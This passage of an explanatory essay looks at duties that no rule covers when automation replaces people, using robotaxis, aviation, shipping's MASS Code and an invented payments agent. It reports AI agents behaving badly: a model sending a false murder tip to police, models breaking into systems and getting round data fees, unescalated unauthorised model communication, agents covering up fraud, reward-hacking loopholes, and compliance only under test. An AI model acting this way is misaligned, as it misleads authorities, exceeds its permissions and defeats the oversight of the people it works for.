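Early one morning in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish truck. A driverless Cruise car coming the other way stopped and stayed there, blocking the engine. The engine got through only when the rubbish truck's driver ran back and moved the truck, as Aarian Marshall reported in *An Autonomous Car Blocked a Fire Truck Responding to an Emergency* (Wired, 2022).

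California's vehicle code requires a driver who hears a siren to yield, pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, stop, and "remain stopped" until the emergency vehicle has passed. A driver in a narrow street knows that staying put can be the wrong thing to do, and reverses. A machine built from the text may not. Split into tasks, the event looks like this:

| Task | What a driver would have done | Rule in 2022 | Code |
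|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over for the siren | Pulled over | Vehicle code | Breach, if there was room |
| Back up so that the engine could pass | Reversed | None that mentions reversing | Possible void |
| Go to a stuck car and move it | Was already in it | None | Void |
| Answer for a traffic offence | Taken the ticket | Traffic law, with nobody in the car to cite | Unclear rule |

A lawyer could reply that "yield" covers reversing, which would make the second row a breach as well. It is harder to argue that an existing rule covers the third row. The law never required a driver to come to the car, because the driver was already in it. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, confirms that more than four years later California still did not require robotaxi companies to provide on-scene help when their cars crashed or blocked the way. Conklin lobbies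 for the state's cities, which want the companies to bear this cost, but the description of the law matches the legislature's response.

That response had two parts, and the first was AB 1777, a 2024 law. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* lists the law's subjects as emergency response, incident reporting, traffic citations and geofencing. Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, describes the two provisions that police and firefighters wanted most, the power to cite a manufacturer and the power to order cars out of an area in an emergency. A manufacturer that receives such an order has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

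Police had nobody to ticket at the San Bruno stop in September 2025 because the rule the legislature had written for such cases was not yet in force. A coder working only from the news report would list the gap without knowing that lawmakers had found it at least a year earlier.

The second part was SB 1246, which deals with stuck cars. It passed the state Senate by 27 votes to 9 (Assembly Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor also proposed fines for driverless cars that interfere with emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). SB 1246 was law by early October. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that it allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that companies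 must provide stronger support from 2028. For that support, a mid-2026 version of the bill summarised by CalMatters required companies to have enough remote staff for the largest number of cars that might call for help at once, and to send a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the state's motor vehicle department had already spent ten months taking comments on its own rules, and that the bill would add rigid mandates to them. Some of the bill overlaps with those rules. The objection is weaker for the stuck car, because Conklin still described on-scene help as unregulated in August, after the department's rules had taken effect.

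The 30-minute threshold deserves more criticism than it has received. The Arizona fire chief who asked for one standard procedure said that crews have four minutes to reach a scene. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, confirms that the penalty starts only after 30 minutes. A car could block a fire engine for 25 minutes while a house burns down, and the company would not be fined. The technician's duty to set out immediately may do more good than the fine if the technician is near enough.

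Serious robotaxi incidents often clearly break existing rules. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard". The department acted because cars had driven through roadworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Traffic law already requires drivers to obey roadwork signs and barriers, and the department could act without waiting for the legislature.

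### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a web-browsing agent, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the message as spam, and no detective received it.

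*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Officials later met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

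A person hired to try out web forms would have seen that this was a murder inquiry and not pressed the button. If they had pressed it by accident, they would have contacted the police the same day to withdraw the tip.

Pennsylvania law covers the first task when a person does it, because it is a crime to give the police information that one knows to be false. It is doubtful whether a model knows anything in the legal sense, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when it was sent. The rule is unclear in the same way as market manipulation laws that depend on a trader's intention.

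For the second task, telling the owner of the website, several laws look relevant and none seems to fit:

- Data-breach laws require a company to notify people when an intruder obtains their personal information. The model obtained none.
- California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers things such as stolen model weights or a loss of control that hurts someone. The report also goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so even a qualifying incident would not oblige the company to tell the Philadelphia police.
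- The criminal law on false reports forbids sending one knowingly. It contains no duty to correct one sent by mistake.

The cell for "tell the owner of a website what the agent did there" therefore appears to be empty, so no deadline applies. Anthropic reported the incident nine days after discovering it, which would have met California's 15-day limit had it applied. The police complained mainly about the 72 days before discovery, which a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten. A better rule would also require the company to check its agents' logs within a fixed time.

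Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and getting round a token or fee that protected data. The company judges that these cases had minimal effects, and it notified every government agency involved. It withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but a coder cannot check which rules applied to an unnamed website. The Philadelphia case is easier to code because the police spoke publicly.

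### Accidents that people prevented

Failure records show what went wrong after a person left, and records of successes from when people still did the work can show what those people contributed. Aviation has the best records of such successes.

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a joint industry and FAA working group, found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. This is the figure researchers quote most often. It came from line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit and notes the problems the pilots meet and how they respond.

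At NASA, Jon Holbrook and colleagues (2019) used this figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* to question the habit of describing pilots mainly as a source of error. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. Between 2007 and 2016, airliners made about 244 million flights worldwide and had 388 accidents.
2. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, a common estimate, that makes about 310.
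3. If crews handled a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so about 49 million times.
4. For each accident involving human error, there were therefore about 157,000 flights on which a crew coped with a malfunction.

The calculation shows that safety boards investigate a few hundred flights in great detail and learn little about tens of millions on which somebody did something useful. It doesn't establish how many accidents pilots prevented. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a faulty sensor with a working spare, and would not have caused an accident if the crew had ignored them. Automation could have handled others.

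To study those other flights, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about routine work and reread voluntary safety reports for what people had done well. A coder can use the four questions on such material with one change, asking what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

The landing on the Hudson River is a good case to try. On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after take-off from New York. The crew turned to the checklist for a double engine failure, which was written for a failure at cruising altitude, where they would have had far more time. They completed about a third of it. But the captain had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, which was a later step on the checklist than the crew reached. In its accident report, the National Transportation Safety Board credited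 this with keeping the aircraft's electrical power and flight-control protections working until it reached the water. All 155 people on board survived.

The written procedure included the task, so strictly speaking there was no gap, but doing that task first took judgement that the procedure did not supply. An automated system that followed the checklist exactly would have reached the river before the generator.

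Shipping, finance and robotaxis have no equivalent of the cockpit audits. For example, nobody rode with taxi drivers to record how often they woke a passenger or backed up for a fire engine.

### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects failures so that developers don't repeat them, a purpose it borrowed from aviation. Its entries come largely from news reports. Researchers could check each entry against the law in force at the time and record whether any rule required the task that was left undone. Nobody seems to have published such a study in 2025 or 2026.

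The closest is *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), in which Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database. They accept that press reports are a poor guide to technical causes, so they looked at who responded after a failure and how. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that the response depended heavily on who had built the system and who had been harmed. These findings suggest that a name in the duty-holder column of a coverage table may mean little in practice, but they don't fill in the column for rules.

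A full mapping would probably yield fewer voids than the size of the database suggests. Richards and colleagues describe typical entries as ranging from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. Fraud is already illegal, so a deepfake scam breaks an existing rule with a new tool, and in many entries the AI did not take over anyone's role. The entries would also be difficult to code. Kevin Paeth and colleagues, who helped to run the database, reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even basic facts about an incident are often uncertain. If the date is unclear, an editor may be unable to tell which rules were in force.

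### What the records leave out

An incident enters a record only if somebody notices it and has a reason to report it. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but not cases where a car blocks a fire engine without touching it. San Francisco's fire department therefore kept its own count, and by August 2023 it had recorded 55 cases of interference that year. Almost none of them were in the federal database, where a researcher looking for duties that no rule covers would look first.

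People inside companies may notice something odd and not report it. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026 and that nobody escalated it. The office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen similar signs before 23 July. Telling a colleague that something looks wrong is an implicit duty, and when people neglect it, the incident goes unrecorded.

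Even a company that searches hard can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company published this on 9 September and discovered the Philadelphia tip nearly three weeks later.

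Calculating a failure rate requires the number of times a model could have broken in, which nobody has published. Dividing four by 481 million transcripts would not give that rate, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. Similarly, nobody can compare Austin's 99 emergency calls about Waymo passengers with a figure for ordinary taxis, because a driver who woke a passenger had no reason to report it. In the cockpit audits, observers choose the flights beforehand and write up the uneventful ones too, so "20% of flights" is a real proportion.

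NASA runs a voluntary reporting system, and pilots have sent it well over a million reports since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, which gives them a strong reason to report. The system therefore collects many near misses that would otherwise stay private. NASA warns users not to calculate rates from the reports, since nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

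Near-miss reports provide evidence sooner, but something still has to go wrong first. A rule can then take a long time to follow. The rule on stub quotes came seven months after a crash that investors across the country had watched. The Cruise car blocked the fire engine in April 2022, and the companies' new duties to support emergency crews begin in 2028.

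## Exercises that look for harm within the rules

A team can also search for missing duties by imagining a harm before it happens. In *red-team scoping*, it looks for ways an AI system in a person's old role could cause harm while the system and its employer obey every written rule. In security testing, a red team plays the attacker. Here the team attacks the rule book, so its members may not hack the AI system or trick it into ignoring its instructions. The exercise has four steps:

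1. Fix the role and the AI's powers, including what it can read, spend, send and change.
2. Name a harm.
3. Find a way to reach the harm without breaking a written rule. A referee who knows the rules rejects any move that breaks one.
4. Ask someone who has done the job what they would have done at each point, and record the habit that would have prevented the harm.

The team then adds each habit to a coverage table and looks for a rule that requires it. Starting from a harm can lead the team to a task nobody had thought to list.

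### An invented payments agent

The company in this example, its rules and its staff are invented. A food wholesaler replaces its payments officer with an AI agent. The agent can read invoices, compare them with orders, return them to suppliers and pay up to £20,000 without approval. The owner has told it to obey the company's payment rules and otherwise keep money in the savings account for as long as possible. Two of the rules matter here:

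- Pay a valid invoice within 30 days of receiving it.
- Return any invoice that contains an error. The 30 days start again when the corrected version arrives.

The team consists of a retired payments officer, a lawyer who acts as referee, and two people who play the agent. They choose the harm: a small cheese maker goes out of business while the wholesaler owes it money. The cheese maker can last 60 days without this payment. Its invoice, for £18,000, has a wrong postcode and no order number. The players find this route:

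- Day 0: The invoice arrives.
- Day 29: The agent returns it because of the postcode. The cheese maker corrects the postcode the same day.
- Day 58: The agent returns it because of the order number. The cheese maker adds the number the same day.
- Day 60: The cheese maker runs out of money and closes.
- Day 88: The payment falls due.

The lawyer allows every move. At 4% interest, the wholesaler gains about £114 by keeping £18,000 for an extra 58 days.

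The retired officer says she would have phoned the cheese maker on the first day and had both mistakes corrected by lunchtime. No rule required this. She made such calls because an invoice that went back and forth made more work for her, whereas returning one takes the agent almost no effort. On the phone she would also have heard how badly the cheese maker needed the money, and she would have told the owner.

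In a second round, the harm is that the wholesaler wastes money. The players find a monthly order for cleaning a warehouse that the wholesaler has emptied but still rents. The cleaners still come and their invoices match the order, so the agent keeps paying. The officer would have remembered the move and asked whether the wholesaler still needed the cleaners.

The lawyer then searches the company's rules, its contracts and the law on late payment, and the team fills in the table:

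| Task the officer used to do | Rule that requires it | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a supplier about every error as soon as the invoice arrives | — | — |
| Tell the owner that a supplier is in trouble | — | — |
| Ask whether the company still needs what it is paying for | General standard: directors must take reasonable care | The directors |

The first two rows are possible voids. The players may have made the agent more ruthless than a real one, and many current models would probably mention both errors immediately. The team can test this by giving the same invoices to the agent the company plans to use. Even if that agent behaves well, the table will still list no rule for either row.

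### What regulators have tried

British financial regulators have begun several exercises with AI, though none follows all four steps. The Bank of England's work on trading comes closest. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, and working with foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests were to focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

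Herding is a good subject for red-team scoping because every trade can be lawful even when traders all rush to buy or sell together. To find a missing duty, the Bank of England would also have to ask human dealers why some of them held back. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) describes a separate exercise as a war game. That exercise is about job losses and unpaid loans, so it is less likely to reveal such duties.

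FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, telling a conference in June 2026 that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. If she is right, a regulator cannot preserve habits like the officer's phone call simply by requiring a human to approve each payment.

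The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, lets firms try AI in real markets under its supervision. It received 67 responses to its proposals for this "live testing", according to the FCA's *FS25/5*. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and worked on uses such as financial advice and help with debt. The second group began testing in April 2026. Its eight members are Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026). Their projects include detecting money laundering and letting AI agents make payments. Firms at an earlier stage can use a separate "Supercharged Sandbox".

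The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to know which gaps the tests have exposed. Live testing may also be better at finding faults in a product than gaps in the rules. A bank that volunteers its own AI debt adviser will learn whether customers get correct answers, but it has less reason to ask what a human adviser did when a caller was crying.

Other FCA work suggests where the regulator expects problems. Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reports that the FCA will consider whether payments by AI agents need new or different rules. Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA followed in July 2026. In its summary of the review, the law firm A&O Shearman says that two central regimes will stay as they are: the one that makes senior managers personally answerable, and the Consumer Duty, a general standard for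 how firms treat retail customers. The firm expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. That would clarify some rules, but a compliance team would still have to work out which of its staff's habits the Consumer Duty relied on.

### Lists of things to think of

A team that has run out of ideas can use a *prompt list*, a set of hazards and situations that other people have thought of. The best-known example in automation is UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles first issued in 2020. A manufacturer using it writes a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The standard supplies long lists of points for the manufacturer to address in that argument.

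Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of the Underwriters Labs safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls it a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives two examples, lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. A human driver would probably see the treads and steer round them without thinking of this as a skill.

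The standard's lists are "non-exhaustive," and design teams are expected to add to them, according to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute. The scope also describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

Such lists could soon matter more for trucks. A bill in Congress would require makers of driverless trucks to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as ones without automated driving, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation behind UL 4600. As with crewless ships, a fair comparison depends on knowing what the people being replaced did.

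People can write a list of prompts for office work without waiting for a standard, by turning each void that another method finds into a prompt. For example, the case of the frightened bank customer can become "Who notices that the customer is under pressure?", and the false murder tip in Philadelphia can become "Who tells an outsider about our mistake?"

### Searching the law for loopholes

Language models can help with the third step, finding a route to harm that the rules allow. Much of this work comes from tax law, where clients pay advisers to find such routes. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to find ways of minimising tax, so that Congress or the Treasury could close them in advance. Some models would read the raw text of tax law and others would try combinations of facts and rules, according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden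 tax shelters* (2023).

A later project, *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025), translated legal rules into computer code and let simulated taxpayers explore what the code allowed. This exposed loopholes in a worked example. The main obstacle was translating the rules, which even large language models did not do well enough.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme left the law in ordinary English. They compiled 36 known tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to write out and verify. In one test they changed a step in every strategy so that it could no longer work. A tax expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. A search tool with this weakness would waste a lot of lawyers' time. However, an older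 OpenAI model, o1-preview, devised a working strategy that appears to be new. The three researchers had predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to do this from the text of the law alone, as they recall in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025).

Flaws in the law can go unnoticed for a long time. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but people didn't realise how many members this might affect until 2017. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses this case to introduce a test in which lawyers planted flaws in real statutes. One lawyer narrowed some definitions so that conduct most people would assume was illegal fell outside the law. The best of six models found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error that includes zero. Those models are now well out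 of date, and Sadler and Sherburn report no score for human lawyers on the test.

A more recent experiment had much better results. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a language model to score as highly as possible in a simulation of each set. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of those the fixes had closed. In a simulation of air travel, for example, it learned to book a flight that connects in the city the traveller wants, get off there, and carry only hand luggage, since a checked suitcase would travel on.

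The extra training may have contributed less than this suggests, because the same model without it found 54% when given as many attempts. Some of the loopholes may also have been in the model's training data, since all of them were public. But for someone checking a draft rule, it matters little whether the model reasoned its way to a loophole or reproduced a similar one from its training data.

Whenever a strategy succeeded in the experiment, the system added a rule against it, but the model often satisfied the wording of the new rule while continuing to exploit the same weakness. A team should therefore repeat the exercise after adding a rule. If the invented wholesaler requires its agent to report all errors within two days, for example, the agent might start disputing the quality of the cheese. A company also cannot rely on the model to object. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review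 its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

A loophole search finds actions that the rules allow, but it does not identify the human habits that used to prevent them. A model could easily discover that returning an invoice restarts the clock, but the team learned about the phone call from the retired officer.

### People who refuse and people who report

Sometimes the missing habit is refusal. Suppose the wholesaler's owner tells the agent to use every lawful means to delay paying a supplier who has complained about him. The payments officer might have refused or quietly paid on time, though no rule required her to do either.

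*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI agents that care only about their superiors' interests would remove this safeguard.

They also imagine a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note, the pharmacist stops the medicine, and the damage is done before a lawyer can act. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person", the pharmacist was deceived, and the state is immune in this example. The constitution still forbids the act, but the duty-holder cell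 is empty.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods. This would restore some of what a conscientious official provides when given an order like the warden's. It would not help the wholesaler's supplier, because the owner's order is lawful, and in general an agent could follow every law without filling any of the voids.

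In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that an agent that obeys the letter of the law may look for the nearest strategy that the wording permits, while one that obeys its spirit must judge what the law is for. That requires the contested moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law. Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while someone is testing it. The objection about letter and spirit is strong for vague laws but weaker in the warden's case, since an agent needs little moral theory to recognise that it should not forge a note to withhold medicine.

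Other critics worry about too much obedience. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the concern that machines might apply laws more rigidly than legislators ever intended. An agent that refuses too often would also be less useful without being any safer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that perfect obedience is probably the wrong goal, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

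People in a role may also report wrongdoing to someone outside the organisation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of whistleblowing as a "non-obligatory act of disclosure", which makes it an implicit duty almost by definition. It also usually breaks a written rule, because the whistleblower has promised to keep the organisation's secrets. A machine that obeys every rule will keep those secrets, and may even help to hide the wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in situations where a company's interests conflicted with the law, and found that some covered up fraud and violent crime.

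Letting machines report whatever looks suspicious would create new dangers. An agent works for its user but also answers to the company that built it, and either may have confided in it. Slavkovik and colleagues would treat only reports about the company as whistleblowing. The agent would normally go first to the company's compliance staff and then to an independent auditor or a regulator, though in urgent cases it could go straight to the auditor or regulator. Someone would have to verify each report, as the false tip in Philadelphia suggests, and the system would need protection against false reports.

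Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that a European Union directive protecting people who report breaches of EU law may not protect an engineer who builds a machine to report them. If it does not, few engineers will want to build one.

### What studies of similar exercises have found

Nobody seems to have measured how many voids red-team scoping finds. The closest evidence is about the *premortem*, an exercise in which members of a project team imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist behind the critical decision method, designed it for project teams.

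Klein's article in the Harvard Business Review cites a 1989 study for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. This overstates the evidence, because the participants were explaining imagined events and nobody could check which of their reasons were correct.

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) is a better test. It compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming among 101 experienced managers and engineers. Collins reports in *The premortem* that the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to their plans. This supports starting by assuming that a harm has already happened, as red-team scoping does. But a plausible risk may never occur, and the participants were looking for causes of project failure,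 not for duties that no rule covers.

Collins also describes a crisis-planning experiment in which a premortem made people less confident in their plan. Their confidence rose again once they had proposed solutions, and it rose more than in the other groups. A company could likewise become more confident after filling two empty cells in its coverage table, although it would have learned nothing about the harms it did not try in the exercise.

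The most serious criticism of these exercises is that a team can find only what it can imagine. Prompt lists and language models widen the search, but both draw mainly on what people have already written down. Changing who takes part may help more. The FCA's test groups consist of banks and technology firms, which know their own products well but see little of what happens to a customer afterwards. At the wholesaler, the retired officer could describe the phone call because she used to make it. A cheese maker might have named a harm that nobody at the wholesaler had heard of.

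## How much the methods miss

Nobody has a complete list of the voids in any role, so researchers can't count how many a method missed. They can judge this indirectly by comparing an old list of gaps with what regulators produced after several more years of work, or by searching the same system twice and seeing how far the results agree.

### Shipping's list, five years later

The IMO's review of its safety treaties, which ended in May 2021, identified eleven common gaps and themes. The IMO thought a single code for autonomous ships would probably be the best way to deal with them (IMO, 2021). The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the resulting *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (IMO, 2026) in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is not binding, so its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall".

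The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). It leaves out passenger ships, such as the Oslo ferries on which DNV tested its risk tool. It applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, even on a ship with a crew.

In the table, "closed" means only that the Code contains a usable answer, not that anyone has shown the answer works at sea.

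| Gap listed in 2021 | What the Code provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 44 definitions | Closed |
| Who counts as master, crew or responsible person | One human master is responsible at all times, on board or ashore | Closed |
| Whether a remote operator is a seafarer | Qualifications at least equal to a seafarer's, but no answer on status | Open |
| What a remote control station must do | A chapter of requirements, and a certificate for each ship a centre runs | Closed |
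| Manual operations and alarms on the bridge | Alerts reach remote operators and, at all times, the master | Closed |
| Firefighting, cargo work and maintenance | Detailed provisions on fire, very general ones on cargo | Partly closed |
| Watchkeeping | Operators may keep watch from shore | Partly closed |
| Search and rescue | A rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and shelter for survivors | Partly closed |
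| Certificates and manuals | New certificates, and access to documents from shore | Closed |
| Information needed for safe operation | Data and the voyage plan available wherever someone navigates the ship | Closed |
| Connectivity and cybersecurity | Chapters on both, but little on the capacity of shared networks | Partly closed |

By this reading, the Code closed six gaps, partly closed four and left one open.

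The alarms are the clearest success. The Code requires alerts to reach the people responsible for the task, even if the bridge is empty. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second one must sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

The Code requires every ship to have a human master, who may work in a remote operations centre but must have the means to intervene. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. Remote operators must always be prepared to take over autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether any function can be completely autonomous under this requirement. Friedman worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text raises the same doubt. The IMO closed this gap by requiring human oversight, so it no longer had to find a duty-holder for a ship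 that nobody oversees.

The Code sets no limit on how many ships one person may command as master. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records a decision that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary for now. The Code also requires the master to be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this requires a master to join a crewless ship at sea if it picks up survivors, although the rescue chapter provides for the survivors to talk to a centre on shore. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a short exception would fix it.

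### A person nobody sees

In 2025 the committee decided that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress, Marine Link reported. The adopted Code keeps that aim, but a flag state may waive the rescue chapter when it approves a ship, as it may waive other chapters on specific functions. The SOLAS duty to help would still apply.

The chapter covers what happens once the master has to help, but not noticing that somebody needs help. Elsewhere, the Code requires a navigation system to be aware of its surroundings "for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation". That may not include noticing a person in the water half a mile away, who is no danger to the ship. The Code also requires compliance with the collision regulations, but doesn't settle whether a camera and a microphone count as sight and hearing.

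On a crewed ship, the code attached to the seafarers' training convention requires lookouts to detect shipwrecked persons, among other things. But under the MASS Code, each flag state may choose whether to apply those watchkeeping standards to operators on shore. If it does not, there may be no rule that requires anyone to notice a person in the water. A ship could then have a ladder, a shelter and an approved rescue plan, and still pass a survivor because neither its equipment nor its operators detected them.

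The Code's provisions on cargo have a similar weakness. They call only for "consideration" of whether monitoring, securing and emergency response need special arrangements. An owner could consider the problem of leaking containers, decide that no special arrangement was needed, and still comply with the Code.

### What the 2021 list lacked

Five subjects in the Code were not separate items on the 2021 list:

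- fallback states;
- principles for software;
- overriding the navigation system;
- transferring control from one place to another;
- running several ships from one centre.

A *fallback state* is a planned condition that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. It might include dropping anchor. Crews have always improvised something similar, so this is the closest of the five to an implicit duty. The other four are mostly problems that the technology creates, such as having to override an autonomous navigation system.

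The 2021 reviewers considered each degree of autonomy separately, but the Code describes modes of operation that can change during a voyage. It requires that the ship stay under control during a transfer and that two places never control it at once.

The list missed these five subjects and contained the other 11 of 16, or 69%. This score deserves little weight because some subjects fill a chapter and others a single clause, and because the detailed findings behind the 2021 list may have touched on some of the five. The true share is probably lower, since the Code's drafters had five more years of trials and debate but still could not include a duty that nobody had thought of.

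Friedman raises a possible gap that the Code does not address. UNCLOS defines marine pollution as something introduced by "man", so a spill caused by an autonomous system might not count. This argument looks weak because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and the Code keeps a human in charge. Friedman's concern about surveillance is stronger. An autonomous ship's sensors may gather information about a coastal state without anyone intending it, and the state could argue that the ship has lost its right of innocent passage.

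The Code also requires owners to submit a "regulatory gap analysis", but the form is designed for conflicts with existing rules. It has one column for the affected rule and another for the deviation from it, so it has no place for a task that no rule covers. Owners must separately submit a summary of how they divide tasks between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. An analyst could turn that summary into a coverage table by finding which rule, if any, covers each task.

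### Learning from ships in service

The IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships that use the Code. In May 2026 its working group ran out of time to discuss how this would work, and the committee left the framework, including a reporting template, for its December session. The outcome was not yet public in early December.

The template will affect which gaps the IMO discovers. If it has fields only for equipment faults and rules that were hard to follow, it will miss many voids. Another field could record work that port staff, coastguards or other ships had to do because the ship had no crew, which would give the IMO the right material for incident mining.

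The IMO expects to adopt a binding code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026). Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the IMO does not have to complete the experience-building phase before adopting the code. If it runs short of time, it could therefore adopt the rules before most of the evidence arrives.

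### Two searches of the same system

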